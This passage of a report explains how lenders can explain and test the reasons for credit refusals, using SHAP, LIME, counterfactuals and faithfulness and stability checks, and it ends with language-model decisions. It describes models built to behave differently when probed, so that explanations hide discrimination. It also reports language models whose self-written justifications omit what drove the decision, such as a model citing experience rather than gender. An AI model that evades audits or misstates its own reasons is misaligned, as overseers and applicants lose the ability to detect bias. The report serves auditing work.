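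In the most pronounced case, the applicant had a serious recent late payment and was using 53% of her card limit. When she was compared with a random set of people who had narrowly passed, late payments were by far the main reason, and her card use counted slightly in her favour. Card use became the main reason when she was compared with similar people who had narrowly passed, because they all had late payments too but used only 27% of their limits on average. Such changes may not occur at the same 32% rate among a real lender's applicants. But both sets consisted of people just over the pass mark, so a lender that decides to compare applicants with this group must still choose which of its members to use.

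### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, explains a complex model by imitating it near a single case. It works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case. For a loan application, this means varying the income, debts and other figures.
2. Run each copy through the model and record the output.
3. Give copies more weight the closer they are to the original.
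4. Fit a simple model to the weighted results, usually a linear formula with only a few inputs. Its weights are the explanation.

LIME finds the simple model *g* that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how poorly *g* approximates the original model *f* on the weighted copies, π sets the weights, and Ω penalises complexity.

If Ana's lender applied LIME to her score and allowed four inputs, LIME would recover the weights in the lender's own formula: 0.04, −3, −40 and 5. These weights do not rank the reasons for her refusal, because a unit of income and a missed payment are on different scales. The lender would also have to apply LIME to the score rather than the yes-or-no decision, because Ana is 80 points below the cutoff. The model would refuse nearly all the slightly altered copies of her application, so LIME would show that no input made any difference.

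LIME has no natural definition of "close", so its user sets the width of the neighbourhood, and a different width can produce different attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear formula will be faithful if the model bends sharply even near the case, and suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. Nair and colleagues see a particular problem with refusals, because a straight line that fits well around Ana may fit badly between her and a distant approved applicant, and the lender has to explain that whole gap. Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression like LIME's returns Shapley values under one particular weighting of the samples. LIME's usual weighting does not, so its attributions may not add up to the model's output.

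*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by default, SHAP queries the model 500 times for each explanation and LIME 5,000 times, which is costly if a supplier charges for each query. The paper proposes fitting a single additive model to decisions the system has already made. The fitting process hides inputs at random so that the additive model learns how much each known value should change a prediction of the system's output.

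Their method defines importance differently from SHAP, and the results can conflict. In a test on diabetes prediction, age lowered one 30-year-old's predicted risk according to their method but raised it according to SHAP. Their method can also attribute a decision to information that the system never received, such as an applicant's race. This could help an auditor who suspects discrimination, but it would be dangerous in a refusal letter, because Regulation B requires reasons that the lender actually considered or scored.

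### Searching for a different outcome

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that would have led to the desired decision. Wachter and colleagues express this as minimising:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here *x* is Ana's application, *x′* is an altered version and *y′* is the target score, 480 points. The first term penalises versions that miss the target, and *d* measures how far an altered version is from the original. The computer keeps increasing λ until it finds a version that scores close enough to 480.

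The explanation depends mostly on how the lender, who has to compare a change in income with a change in missed payments, measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much applicants typically differ, and adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs. But it would probably fail on the data from Ana's lender. If the average applicant has 0.5 missed payments, most probably have none, so the median absolute deviation is zero and dividing by it is impossible.

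The lender would have to decide how much monthly income counts as equivalent to one missed payment. The table shows the results for 800 and 1,250. Each of the three changes brings Ana to exactly 480 if everything else stays the same.

| Change | Distance at 800 per missed payment | Distance at 1,250 per missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| Income of 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
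| One missed payment fewer and income of 3,000 | 1,800 | 2,250 |

At the lower rate the "closest" counterfactual is a clean payment record, and at the higher rate it is a doubled income. Ana can learn little from either about what she can do. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) calls a counterfactual feasible only if it keeps fixed characteristics the same, changes others only in permitted directions and respects cause and effect. Recourse is a feasible counterfactual that also requires few and small changes. *ElliCE* (2026) includes historical records among the things people cannot change, which rules out a clean payment record for Ana unless her current record is wrong. If one missed payment belongs to somebody else, correcting the record would achieve half of the third option, and she would need only the extra income.

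She may not be able to earn 4,000. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) repeats a common criticism that counterfactuals give people a target but not a way to reach it. The figure may also be bad advice, because inputs that are separate in the formula can affect each other in practice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of someone who takes a better-paid job to qualify for credit. His income rises, but his length of employment goes back to zero, and he may be refused again.

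This connection works in Ana's favour. She would need to earn 4,000 only if her debt ratio stayed at 35% while her income doubled, which would require her debts to double too. If the ratio means monthly repayments divided by monthly income, she repays 700 a month. With those repayments unchanged, an income of about 3,080 would be enough, because her ratio would fall to about 23%. If the lender also removed one missed payment, she would need only about 2,490. With both missed payments still on her record, she could qualify by earning 2,500 and cutting her repayments to 375. A lender that offers counterfactuals as advice should link such inputs before searching.

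Advice can also go out of date. If the lender changes its formula or raises the cutoff before Ana reapplies, she may earn 3,080 and still be turned down. Barocas and colleagues list a stable model among the easily overlooked assumptions.

A counterfactual explanation can also leave out the factors that counted most against a person. Barocas and colleagues contrast it with principal reasons, which include those factors even when the person can't change them. They see no natural way to choose between the two, because principal reasons serve procedural fairness while counterfactuals help people plan.

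The lender could send several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, but each one reveals more of the model. If a competitor knew how much Ana's income, missed payments and debt ratio would each have to change on their own to change the decision, it could work out the relative weights of those inputs. If the lender sends only one counterfactual, it has to decide which would suit Ana best without knowing whether she could more easily find a new job or repay a loan.

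Counterfactuals can sometimes expose discrimination. Wachter and colleagues tried their counterfactual search on a neural network that predicted law students' grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. One change it proposed was switching black students' race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

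### Rules and similar past cases

Some methods find the conditions under which a model would almost always make the same decision. One of them, Anchors, alters the case at random and searches for a short if-then rule that holds for nearly all the altered versions. For Ana, it might find that the lender refuses people who earn 2,000 or less, have a debt ratio of at least 35% and have missed two or more payments. The only exceptions are people who have lived at one address for 17 years or more.

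The rule is easy to read, and Ana could check whether she meets each condition. But it doesn't rank the conditions or show how far she was from approval. A shorter rule would be less reliable. Without the condition on debt, for example, it would also cover people with few debts and a long stay at one address, some of whom the lender approves.

Other methods fit a decision tree or a set of rules to the outputs of a complex model to describe its overall behaviour. The resulting tree or rule set, called a surrogate, looks just like an interpretable model, but it doesn't make the decisions, and its outputs may differ from those of the model that does.

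A lender can also show Ana a comparable past case, but it first needs a measure of similarity. For tree models, Sudjianto and Burakov use the proportion of trees in which two applicants end up in the same final branch. The lender's files might contain somebody with Ana's debt ratio and time at her address who earned 3,000, had missed one payment and was approved with 480 points. Such a case proves that this combination is real, and it lets her see whether the lender treats people consistently. It does not explain why the two differences mattered or how much each contributed. The lender would also be disclosing another customer's finances, which the GDPR may not allow. Removing the name may not be enough if the details are unusual.

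### The case for and against an interpretable model

A lender that has not yet built its model can avoid most of these problems by choosing one that people can read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for choosing such models. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a loan application. She writes that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on such data after careful preparation. In her own project on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and interpreting the results helped her team find errors in the data and improve the predictions.

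Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. A model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, was just as accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information about each person. If staff mistyped 1% of them, more than half the forms would contain an error.

Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanations themselves. If a second model agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the person who receives one cannot tell whether it is wrong. Even perfect agreement would not be enough, because the second model might reach the same outputs using different variables. She thinks this happened when journalists at ProPublica fitted a formula containing race to the results of COMPAS. COMPAS may not have used race at all, but age and criminal history are correlated with race.

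This objection is strong against LIME and surrogate trees, which replace the model with an approximation. It is weaker against counterfactuals and exact Shapley values, which come from running the model itself. If a lender changes Ana's income to 4,000, runs the model again and gets an approval, the counterfactual is true of that model, though it may still be incomplete or unhelpful.

An interpretable model also makes it easier to adjust a result when someone has information the model lacks. A loan officer who learns that one missed payment was not Ana's can add 40 points by hand. With a neural network, the officer would have to rerun the case, and could not adjust the result for a fact that is not among the inputs.

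Supporters of complex models first point to their accuracy. Lundberg and Lee observe that these models often get the best results on large modern datasets. In lending, a traditional scorecard gives a card utilisation of 85% the same value whether the applicant has a long, clean credit history or a short one with recent late payments. Sudjianto and Burakov note that boosted trees can treat these two applicants differently. If this improves predictions, the lender can approve more people who would have repaid, and those people may prefer a loan to a clearly explained refusal.

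Ribeiro and colleagues add that a model-agnostic method lets a company compare all kinds of models and detect faults that accuracy figures don't reveal. One of their example classifiers sorted messages about atheism and Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which had nothing to do with either subject.

Companies also have commercial motives. According to Barocas and colleagues, explanations that highlight a few inputs are popular partly because they allow models of any complexity, protect trade secrets and are easy to automate. Rudin admits that she sees no business model for selling a rule that fits on an index card. A lender that buys its scores may therefore be unable to find an interpretable product.

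There are also intermediate options. Nair and colleagues favour models in which only a few inputs interact, and they tested a neural network with a monotonicity constraint. In a credit model, such a constraint can guarantee that an extra missed payment never improves a score.

For ordinary loan applications, Rudin has the better case, but a lender can test it on its own data by building a readable model alongside the complex one and comparing them on past applicants. If the difference is small, the readable model is the safer choice. If the complex model would avoid many wrong refusals, the lender has a serious reason to use it and accept the extra work of explaining it.

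### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to measure which post-hoc method comes closest to meeting the law's requirements. They chose ten methods that appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys, including SHAP, LIME and Anchors, and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. They then decided which properties each provision of the AI Act requires, giving mandatory properties a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5.

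Article 86 does not list any technical properties, so the team had to infer them from its text and purpose. They concluded that it requires five of the seven:

| Property | Weight | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: includes only inputs that mattered | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Faithfulness: omits no input that mattered | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Robustness: similar cases get similar explanations | 1 | 4 | 1 |
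| Robustness: resists deliberate manipulation | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Complexity: uses few inputs | 1 | 3 | 5 |

To obtain a score, they divide each rating by 5, take the weighted average within each of the three categories, and then average the categories. SHAP gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity:

SHAP = (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80

For Anchors, faithfulness is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70. Robustness is (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33, and complexity is 1.0:

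Anchors = (0.70 + 0.33 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.68

SHAP ranks first and Anchors second. The published ranking puts RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build a set of rules, third with 0.67, but the same arithmetic also gives 0.67 to DiCE, which generates several different counterfactuals, and CEM, which looks for the smallest set of present or absent features that determines the output. The team excludes methods that describe only a model's overall behaviour, because Article 86 concerns individual decisions.

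Anchors ranks high because short explanations count for a third of the score. It received the lowest possible rating, 1, for stability, meaning that Ana might get a different rule each time the lender ran it. A rating of 1 means that a method lacks the property, but dividing by 5 still gives it 0.2. If a rating of 1 counted as zero, SHAP would score 0.75 and Anchors 0.60, although their order would stay the same.

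The larger weakness is in the ratings. ChatGPT drafted them, and the three researchers revised every one after consulting the literature. They did not measure the methods on a common set of decisions, and they caution that the ratings are meaningful only relative to one another. SHAP's score of 0.80 therefore does not mean that it meets 80% of Article 86. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this did not test the ratings. For example, raising the stability rating of Anchors from 1 to 2 would lift its score to 0.72, above the methods in joint third place.

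The framework also leaves out interpretable models that make the decisions themselves, so it cannot help a lender choose between Ana's formula and a neural network. No technique could satisfy the AI Act alone. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) examined a system for managing hospital beds and found that compliance also requires measures such as risk management and legal assessment.

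Lenders can reasonably use the scores to draw up a shortlist. They should not rely too much on SHAP's stability rating of 4, which assumes a fixed model and input and does not account for the choice of reference group.

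## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

A respected method can still produce a false explanation. A letter that blamed Ana's refusal on her short time at her address would sound reasonable, and nobody could tell from reading it that her missed payments had counted for more. Someone has to test the explanation against the model. Three properties are worth testing:

- Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did in the case at hand.
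- Stability is whether the same case, or nearly the same case, gets the same explanation each time.
- Sparsity is how few factors the explanation names.

Faithfulness has the clearest legal basis. Regulation B requires reasons that accurately describe what the lender scored, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an account of the procedure a company actually applied. Stability matters because a lender whose method gives different reasons on each run has no good way to choose which to send.

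### Four tests on Ana's refusal

The simplest test of faithfulness is to neutralise the named factor and rescore. The lender replaces Ana's figure with a neutral one, leaves the rest of her application alone and runs the model again. With the averages for all applicants as the neutral figures, the results are:

| Item reset | Ana's figure | Average | New score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | 460 | 60 |
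| Debt ratio | 35% | 25% | 430 | 30 |
| Years at address | 1 | 6 | 425 | 25 |
| Monthly income | 2,000 | 2,500 | 420 | 20 |

An explanation that names her missed payments first passes, but one that names her address first fails, because resetting either of two other items gains her more points. No single reset brings her to the 480 she needed for the loan, but the test is only about which factor counted most.

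The tester must use the same reference group as the explanation. If an explanation compares Ana with people just above the pass mark, she would score 450 with their average income and 440 with their average of one missed payment, so the explanation should list income first. A tester who used the averages for all applicants would wrongly reject that explanation.

The second test is to rerun the method on the unchanged case. An exact calculation on Ana's formula always gives the same answer, but a lender might estimate the averages from a random sample of applicants. Her debt ratio ranks ahead of her address by only 5 points. If the people in one sample had lived at their addresses for an average of 7.5 years instead of 6, her address would replace her debt ratio as the second reason.

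Next, the lender changes the case slightly. If Ana earned 1,850 instead of 2,000, she would lose 26 points for income, which would replace her address as the third reason. The formula would give her fewer points for income, so this change is not a fault in the method. The lender should worry when the reasons change a lot but the points for each figure involved barely change.

Finally, the lender can compare two methods. LIME would recover the weights in Ana's formula, and multiplying each weight by her distance from the average gives the same four numbers as the table. Agreement between methods is reassuring, but it is weak evidence if both rely on the same badly chosen reference group.

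Counting the reasons is enough to check sparsity, but it is more useful to check how much a short list leaves out. Ana scores 135 points below the average applicant. Her missed payments account for 44% of that gap, her missed payments and debt ratio together for 67%, and the top three items for 85%.

### When resetting one factor misleads

The reset test works well on Ana's formula because each item has its own points. Suppose that the lender also deducted 50 points from anyone who had a debt ratio above 30% and had lived at their address for less than two years. Ana's score would then be 350, and three sensible calculations would disagree about her main reason:

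| Item | Points gained by resetting only this item | Points still lost after resetting everything else | Points lost according to Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Debt ratio | 80 | 30 | 55 |
| Years at address | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| Monthly income | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Resetting either her debt ratio or her address cancels the whole extra deduction, so the first column counts the 50 points twice and ranks her missed payments third. The second column omits the 50 points. Shapley values split them equally between her debt ratio and her address. The reset test has the opposite problem if the lender deducts the 50 points from people with *either* weakness. Resetting one doesn't remove the deduction, because the other still triggers it, so the test attributes the 50 points to neither.

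Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show how this can hurt an applicant. In their example, a short credit history and high card use add 4 to the model's measure of risk, but only together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so a letter that gives only two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Correcting the card-use figure alone would reduce the risk by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. But because the letter leaves out card use, the applicant has no reason to check whether that figure is wrong.

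The same could happen to Ana. Under the extra rule, a letter based on the top two Shapley values would mention her missed payments and debts. If she had lived at her address for six years but the lender had recorded one, she would lose 75 points to an error in a factor the letter left out. Shanklin and colleagues find no rule for choosing between the two calculations when they disagree, because Shapley values avoid double counting by splitting a joint effect, while the reset test is better at finding errors worth correcting. In that case, a lender could name all three factors, since Regulation B's commentary discourages only lists of more than four.

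Correlated inputs cause a different problem. A model may have separate inputs for payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. Resetting one may barely change the score, because the other two carry much the same information, and the lender could wrongly conclude that late payments hardly mattered. The lender would also be scoring an impossible person, someone who had paid 90 days late but never 30 days late. Rawal and colleagues point out that such tests depend on the model responding to invented cases as it does to real ones. It is safer to reset all the late-payment inputs together and, as with LIME, to use the score instead of the yes-or-no decision.

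### Different methods, different reasons

Attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes no sense to ask which method is correct, because each rests on different assumptions. One of these is how to replace an input that the method hides. Suppose a method hides Ana's debt ratio. It can fill the gap with debt ratios from the whole reference group, or only with those of people who resemble her in other ways. If people with missed payments tend to have more debt, the second approach uses higher ratios for her and attributes some of the effect of her debts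 to her missed payments. The two approaches always agree only if the inputs are independent, which is rare in credit data. Sarpong and Commey therefore want anyone who reports attributions to state such assumptions, and they provide a ten-item checklist.

A disagreement between two methods is therefore not always an error. A lender should first check whether both used the same reference group and treated hidden inputs in the same way. If they did, it has better grounds to suspect a fault. The lender also can't skip this check by choosing the method with the best reputation. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods on simulated and real tables of data and found that none did best under all conditions. It warns that choosing by reputation can lead to explanations that are "plausible-sounding but inaccurate".

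### One method, five runs

A lender that uses a single explanation method may still get different explanations of the same decision. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, trained five kinds of model on four datasets, two of them about credit. They then held each model fixed and explained every test case five times with SHAP. Each run used a new random sample of 100 people as the reference group, a size widely used in SHAP's own tutorials. The table gives their results for one kind of neural network.

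| Dataset | People tested | Pairs of runs with different top factors | People whose top factor changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The first two results might be tolerable, but the third would not be, because two-thirds of those people could have received a different main reason on a different run. Neural networks often varied more than the other models, so a lender with a simpler model may see less variation, but it would have to measure this on its own data.

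The reasons for a refusal can also be unclear even when the predicted risk is high. The model gave one applicant in the German data a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, the size of his loan ranked from first to sixth and his number of existing credits from second to eleventh. No factor was in the top three in more than three runs.

The usual measure of stability, which adds up how far all the attributions move between runs, would have missed most of this because the total movement was small. But when several factors have nearly equal attributions, a tiny movement can reorder them, and a refusal letter contains only the top few. Lenders should therefore compare the lists of reasons between runs.

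A larger reference sample makes the top factors more consistent between runs. On the Give Me Some Credit data, 49% of pairs of runs had different top-three factors with samples of 100 people, compared with 19% with samples of 1,600. But larger samples take more computing, and even with 100 people, a single run over the 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the random sample with 100 typical profiles. The results were much more stable but often differed from those calculated with everyone in the training data. For a decision tree trained on the Give Me Some Credit data, a lender that tested only for stability would have chosen the typical profiles, even though 89% of the explanations based on them had a different top three from the full calculation, compared with 6% of those based on random samples.

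A lender can avoid random sampling if its model has few enough inputs. Sudjianto and Burakov sort the inputs of their credit model into six groups, so they can calculate exact Shapley values by running it 64 times for each reference person. They caution that attributions can add up perfectly even if the reference group was a poor choice.

Where sampling is unavoidable, the lender has to decide how many runs are enough. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) proposes checking whether the attributions of different factors stay clearly apart over repeated runs. The number of runs had little effect on this measure for LIME, SHAP and DiCE, a counterfactual method. But on one dataset, five runs made the factors look further apart than they were, so five is better treated as a minimum.

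Retraining a model can change the reasons too, even when the training data stay the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on identical data with different random settings and ranked each model's inputs by importance. The order was unstable for 23% of input pairs. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reports that correlated inputs are especially prone to this instability because SHAP has to divide the credit between inputs with overlapping information.

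Researchers can make the rankings more stable by combining about 25 models, at least on simulated data. That may help someone who wants to know which factors generally predict default, but it would not help Ana, whose lender used one particular model to refuse her and owes her the reasons for that refusal. The lender should keep a copy of the exact version it used to score her, or it won't be able to repeat any of these tests if she complains.

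### The 2023 tests of credit tools

Most lenders buy their explanation software. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large independent test of such products, which is now more than three years old. The nonprofit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford gave several companies the same credit models, ranging from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. All the models were built on real American credit records from 2009 to 2017. Five companies named four main factors for each of 3,000 rejected credit card applicants, and the researchers added four versions of open-source tools to the comparison.

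Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they found other applicants who were similar on the four named factors and checked whether the model rejected them too. In the second, they improved the named factors and checked whether the predicted risk fell more than when they improved randomly chosen or closely correlated factors.

Some tools passed both tests, while others did no better than choosing factors at random. The best tools all used SHAP and picked the factors that had raised the applicant's risk most. Tools that used LIME, or that ranked SHAP values by size and ignored their direction, did well on simple models but poorly on complex ones.

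Compared with people just above the pass mark, Ana gains 15 points for her debt ratio and loses 10 for her address. A tool that ignored whether a factor helped or hurt her would rank her debt ratio above her address among the reasons for refusing her, even though her debt ratio helped her.

The more accurate tools often identified different factors for complex models, but most of these disagreements disappeared when the researchers grouped related factors. For example, one tool might identify payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late, but a refusal letter would probably describe both as late payments. Even the best tools gave applicants little to act on, because changing the few factors a tool identified was often not enough to reverse a complex model's refusal.

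The study had limits: the companies could not see the names of some inputs, the models were less polished than those lenders use, and the researchers could compare tools only with one another and with simple benchmarks. Since then, researchers have looked more closely at repeated runs, reference groups and the tests themselves. Regulators have done less, and a final rule that amended Regulation B in April 2026 left the duty to give reasons unchanged.

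### Models built to mislead

The tests so far rely on the lender wanting to know the truth. In 2020, researchers showed that a dishonest company could make both LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations. Both methods test a model on artificially altered cases, which often look unlike any real applicant. The researchers built models that could detect such cases and gave unbiased results for them, while discriminating against real people. The explanations then cited harmless factors.

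Others have since found subtler methods. In 2023, researchers showed that a company could hide a factor's influence by choosing which people went into SHAP's reference sample. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) also cites 2024 work on developing models whose explanations always look harmless. An auditor can make the original trick harder by testing with real applications, as FinRegLab did when it looked up similar applicants. But this will not expose a biased reference sample, so the auditor should choose the sample or at least be able to inspect the lender's choice.

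### What an outsider can conclude

Ana cannot run any of these tests, because she has only the letter. Günther and colleagues studied what someone in her position can learn from an explanation even if the lender is honest and has calculated everything exactly. They begin with all the models that the lender might be using, as far as the recipient knows. Learning her own result rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if the models that remain are more restricted in how they could treat other cases. This is a low bar, but common methods often fail to clear it:

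| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchors (a short if-then rule) | A decision tree of any depth | The depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The depth has a known limit, or the counterfactual is certain to be the closest one |
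| Gradient (how steeply the score changes at the applicant's own figures) | Any smooth function | The steepness can change only gradually |

The proofs rely on how flexible complex models are. SHAP values for Ana depend on the model's average output and on how it scores people, real or invented, who share at least one of her exact figures. A deep enough tree can give any finite group of other applicants any scores and still produce the same SHAP values for her. Ana therefore cannot use those values to rule out any pattern of decisions about the others.

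Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant only that she would have got the loan with an income of 4,000. Even if this is true, she cannot be sure that 4,100 would also have been enough unless she knows more about the model. In theory, a counterfactual like this is informative if it comes with a guarantee that no smaller change would have worked, because she then knows that every case closer to hers would also be refused. Most software uses a quick search that cannot give this guarantee.

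Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of such explanations is still uninformative for the same flexible models, so a consumer group that collected a thousand refusal letters still could not say for certain how the lender would treat the next applicant.

The theory covers tables of data, not text or images, and addresses only what a recipient can conclude with certainty. A thousand letters might still support a good guess, a possibility the paper leaves for later work. No lender uses an infinitely deep tree, but a limit on depth helps the recipient only if she knows about it. Even an informative explanation may be of little practical use.

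Lenders should therefore describe the model along with the reasons. If Ana knows that her score is a sum of four items and that every extra 100 of income adds 4 points, she can work out what her score would have been with an income of 4,100. In theory, telling her only that the score is a sum would not be enough, because the points for each item could still vary unpredictably.

Outside auditors have a similar problem when a company will not let them use its model. They sometimes build an imitation from the company's past decisions and explain that instead. Rawal and colleagues found that the explanations can change when the auditor builds a different imitation, so the company can easily dispute the findings. An authority or court that can see the model is in a much stronger position. Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants put their own "what if" questions to the model. This would also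 help, although each answer would be certain only for the exact case the applicant asked about.

### Is there a common test?

Several groups have tried to standardise how explanations are tested. Quantus, a free software toolkit, has more than thirty measures in six categories, including faithfulness, robustness and complexity. OpenXAI is a benchmark for comparing attribution methods on the same data and models. *XAI-Units* (2025) adapts unit tests from programming to test explanation methods on small models whose behaviour is known in advance. A 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues lists twelve properties of a good explanation. Some, such as correctness and consistency, concern the model, while others, such as whether an explanation suits its user's needs, require tests with people.

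These projects make testing easier, but they don't settle which result a lender should believe when tests disagree. One OpenXAI measure changes the factors that an explanation ranks highest and scores the explanation higher if the model's output moves a lot. Another changes all the remaining factors and scores the explanation higher if the output stays much the same. Under the invented 50-point rule, a letter that names Ana's debt ratio does better on the first kind of test, and a letter that names her missed payments does better on the second.

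Shanklin and colleagues compared eight published measures of faithfulness, including these two. Some check whether the attributions predict how the score will change. Others check whether the score depends on the named factors, or whether those factors alone can produce it. For three of the measures, the researchers proved that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Some researchers have concluded from such conflicts that the measures are too unreliable for real use. Shanklin and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that "faithful" means true to the model, but that a list of factors could mean either that the decision depended on those factors or that they were sufficient for it. They think the explanation's purpose should determine which claim to test. For a refusal letter, they too favour comparing the applicant with people close to the pass mark. The Wells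 Fargo method of Nair and colleagues allows this, but its published example made the comparison with a much stronger applicant, whose value for every input was at the favourable 75th percentile.

Shanklin and colleagues, however, leave the choice of test to the lender when factors work in combination, so a lender could run several tests and report whichever one its explanations passed. To prevent this, the lender should choose the test before seeing the results and write down the reason for its choice.

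None of the laws and guidance described so far sets a minimum standard for how accurately an explanation must describe the model. Regulation B's commentary comes closest, but its two approved methods give Ana different main reasons. Blattner and colleagues noted in 2023 that American law had not generally set thresholds for how transparent a model must be. Neither *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* nor Article 86 of the AI Act provides a test of accuracy.

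Each lender therefore has to set its own standard. Ana's lender might require that the main reason stay the same in at least nine runs out of ten, and that resetting it raise her score more than resetting any factor the letter leaves out. Another lender could choose a different test and a lower threshold, and both could truthfully report that all their explanations had passed.

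## Explaining a decision made with a language model

Suppose Ana's lender dropped its formula and gave a language model her whole file, which contains her application form, three payslips, a bank statement and a letter about why she moved house. The model recommends a refusal. Some employers screen CVs in much the same way. The lender still owes Ana an explanation, but it no longer has a table of points to base it on.

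### Why the usual methods fit badly

Feature attribution needs a list of inputs and a reference value for each. Ana's formula has four inputs, but her file might run to 3,000 words. The lender would have to decide whether to treat words, sentences or facts as the inputs, and work out what an average applicant's letter about moving house looks like to use it as a reference. Deleting single words also produces text that no applicant would write.

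The usual methods become possible again if the lender gives the model a table of figures instead of documents. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues calculated SHAP values for language models that predicted loan repayment from 21 features. Explaining each application took about 440 calls to the model, even with a version of SHAP that needs roughly a fifth as many calls as a common alternative.

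A language model may also answer differently each time it reads the same file, because most systems choose their words partly at random. The answer can also depend on how the question is asked. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs and asked for the judgement in six different ways. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than a pass or fail. When the models compared two candidates, the order of the CVs affected the choice. A candidate could therefore lose because of the order in which the CVs were presented, and an explanation that covered only her qualifications would not reveal this.

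When asked why it recommended a refusal, a language model will generate a clear explanation within seconds, but that explanation may have little to do with what produced the recommendation.

### Three possible explanations

| Explanation | What it is | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written reason | The model's reply when someone asks it to justify its answer | Change a fact in the file and run it again |
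| Reasoning text | The working that many models write before they answer, also called a chain of thought | Change a fact in the file, or alter the working and see whether the answer changes |
| Internal evidence | Measurements of what the model computes while it reads the file | Alter the computation and see whether the answer changes |

A language model generates both its reasoning text and the reasons it gives for an answer. Neither is a record of the computation that produced the answer, so a deployer has to test them like any other claim.

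### Changing one fact

An explanation can fail in two ways, according to Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. It is incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. A lender can look for both faults by changing one fact at a time and running each version of the file many times. Suppose the model refuses Ana in 80 of 100 runs on her original file, and the lender then gets these invented results:

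| Change to the file | Refusals in 100 runs | Original refusals that cited the fact |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 30 | 90% |
| Ten years at her address | 79 | 60% |
| A different first name | 60 | 0% |

The applicant's missed payments affected the decision, and the model's explanations usually included them. The explanations often included her short time at her address, which made almost no difference. They never included her name, although changing it prevented a quarter of the refusals. A letter that gave her short time at her address as a reason would therefore be unsound, and one that gave only her missed payments would be incomplete because it would omit the effect of her name.

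Luo and colleagues reproduce a real example from 2025, in which GPT-3.5, by then an old model, chose between two candidates for a nursing job. Over 100 runs, it chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. One of its explanations cited her greater life and work experience, but none mentioned gender.

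Ana's name may also appear in her email address and on her payslips, so changing it in only one place could make the file inconsistent. Almost any edit can change the model's output, so the lender should compare the effect of changing the name with the effect of an edit that ought to make no difference.

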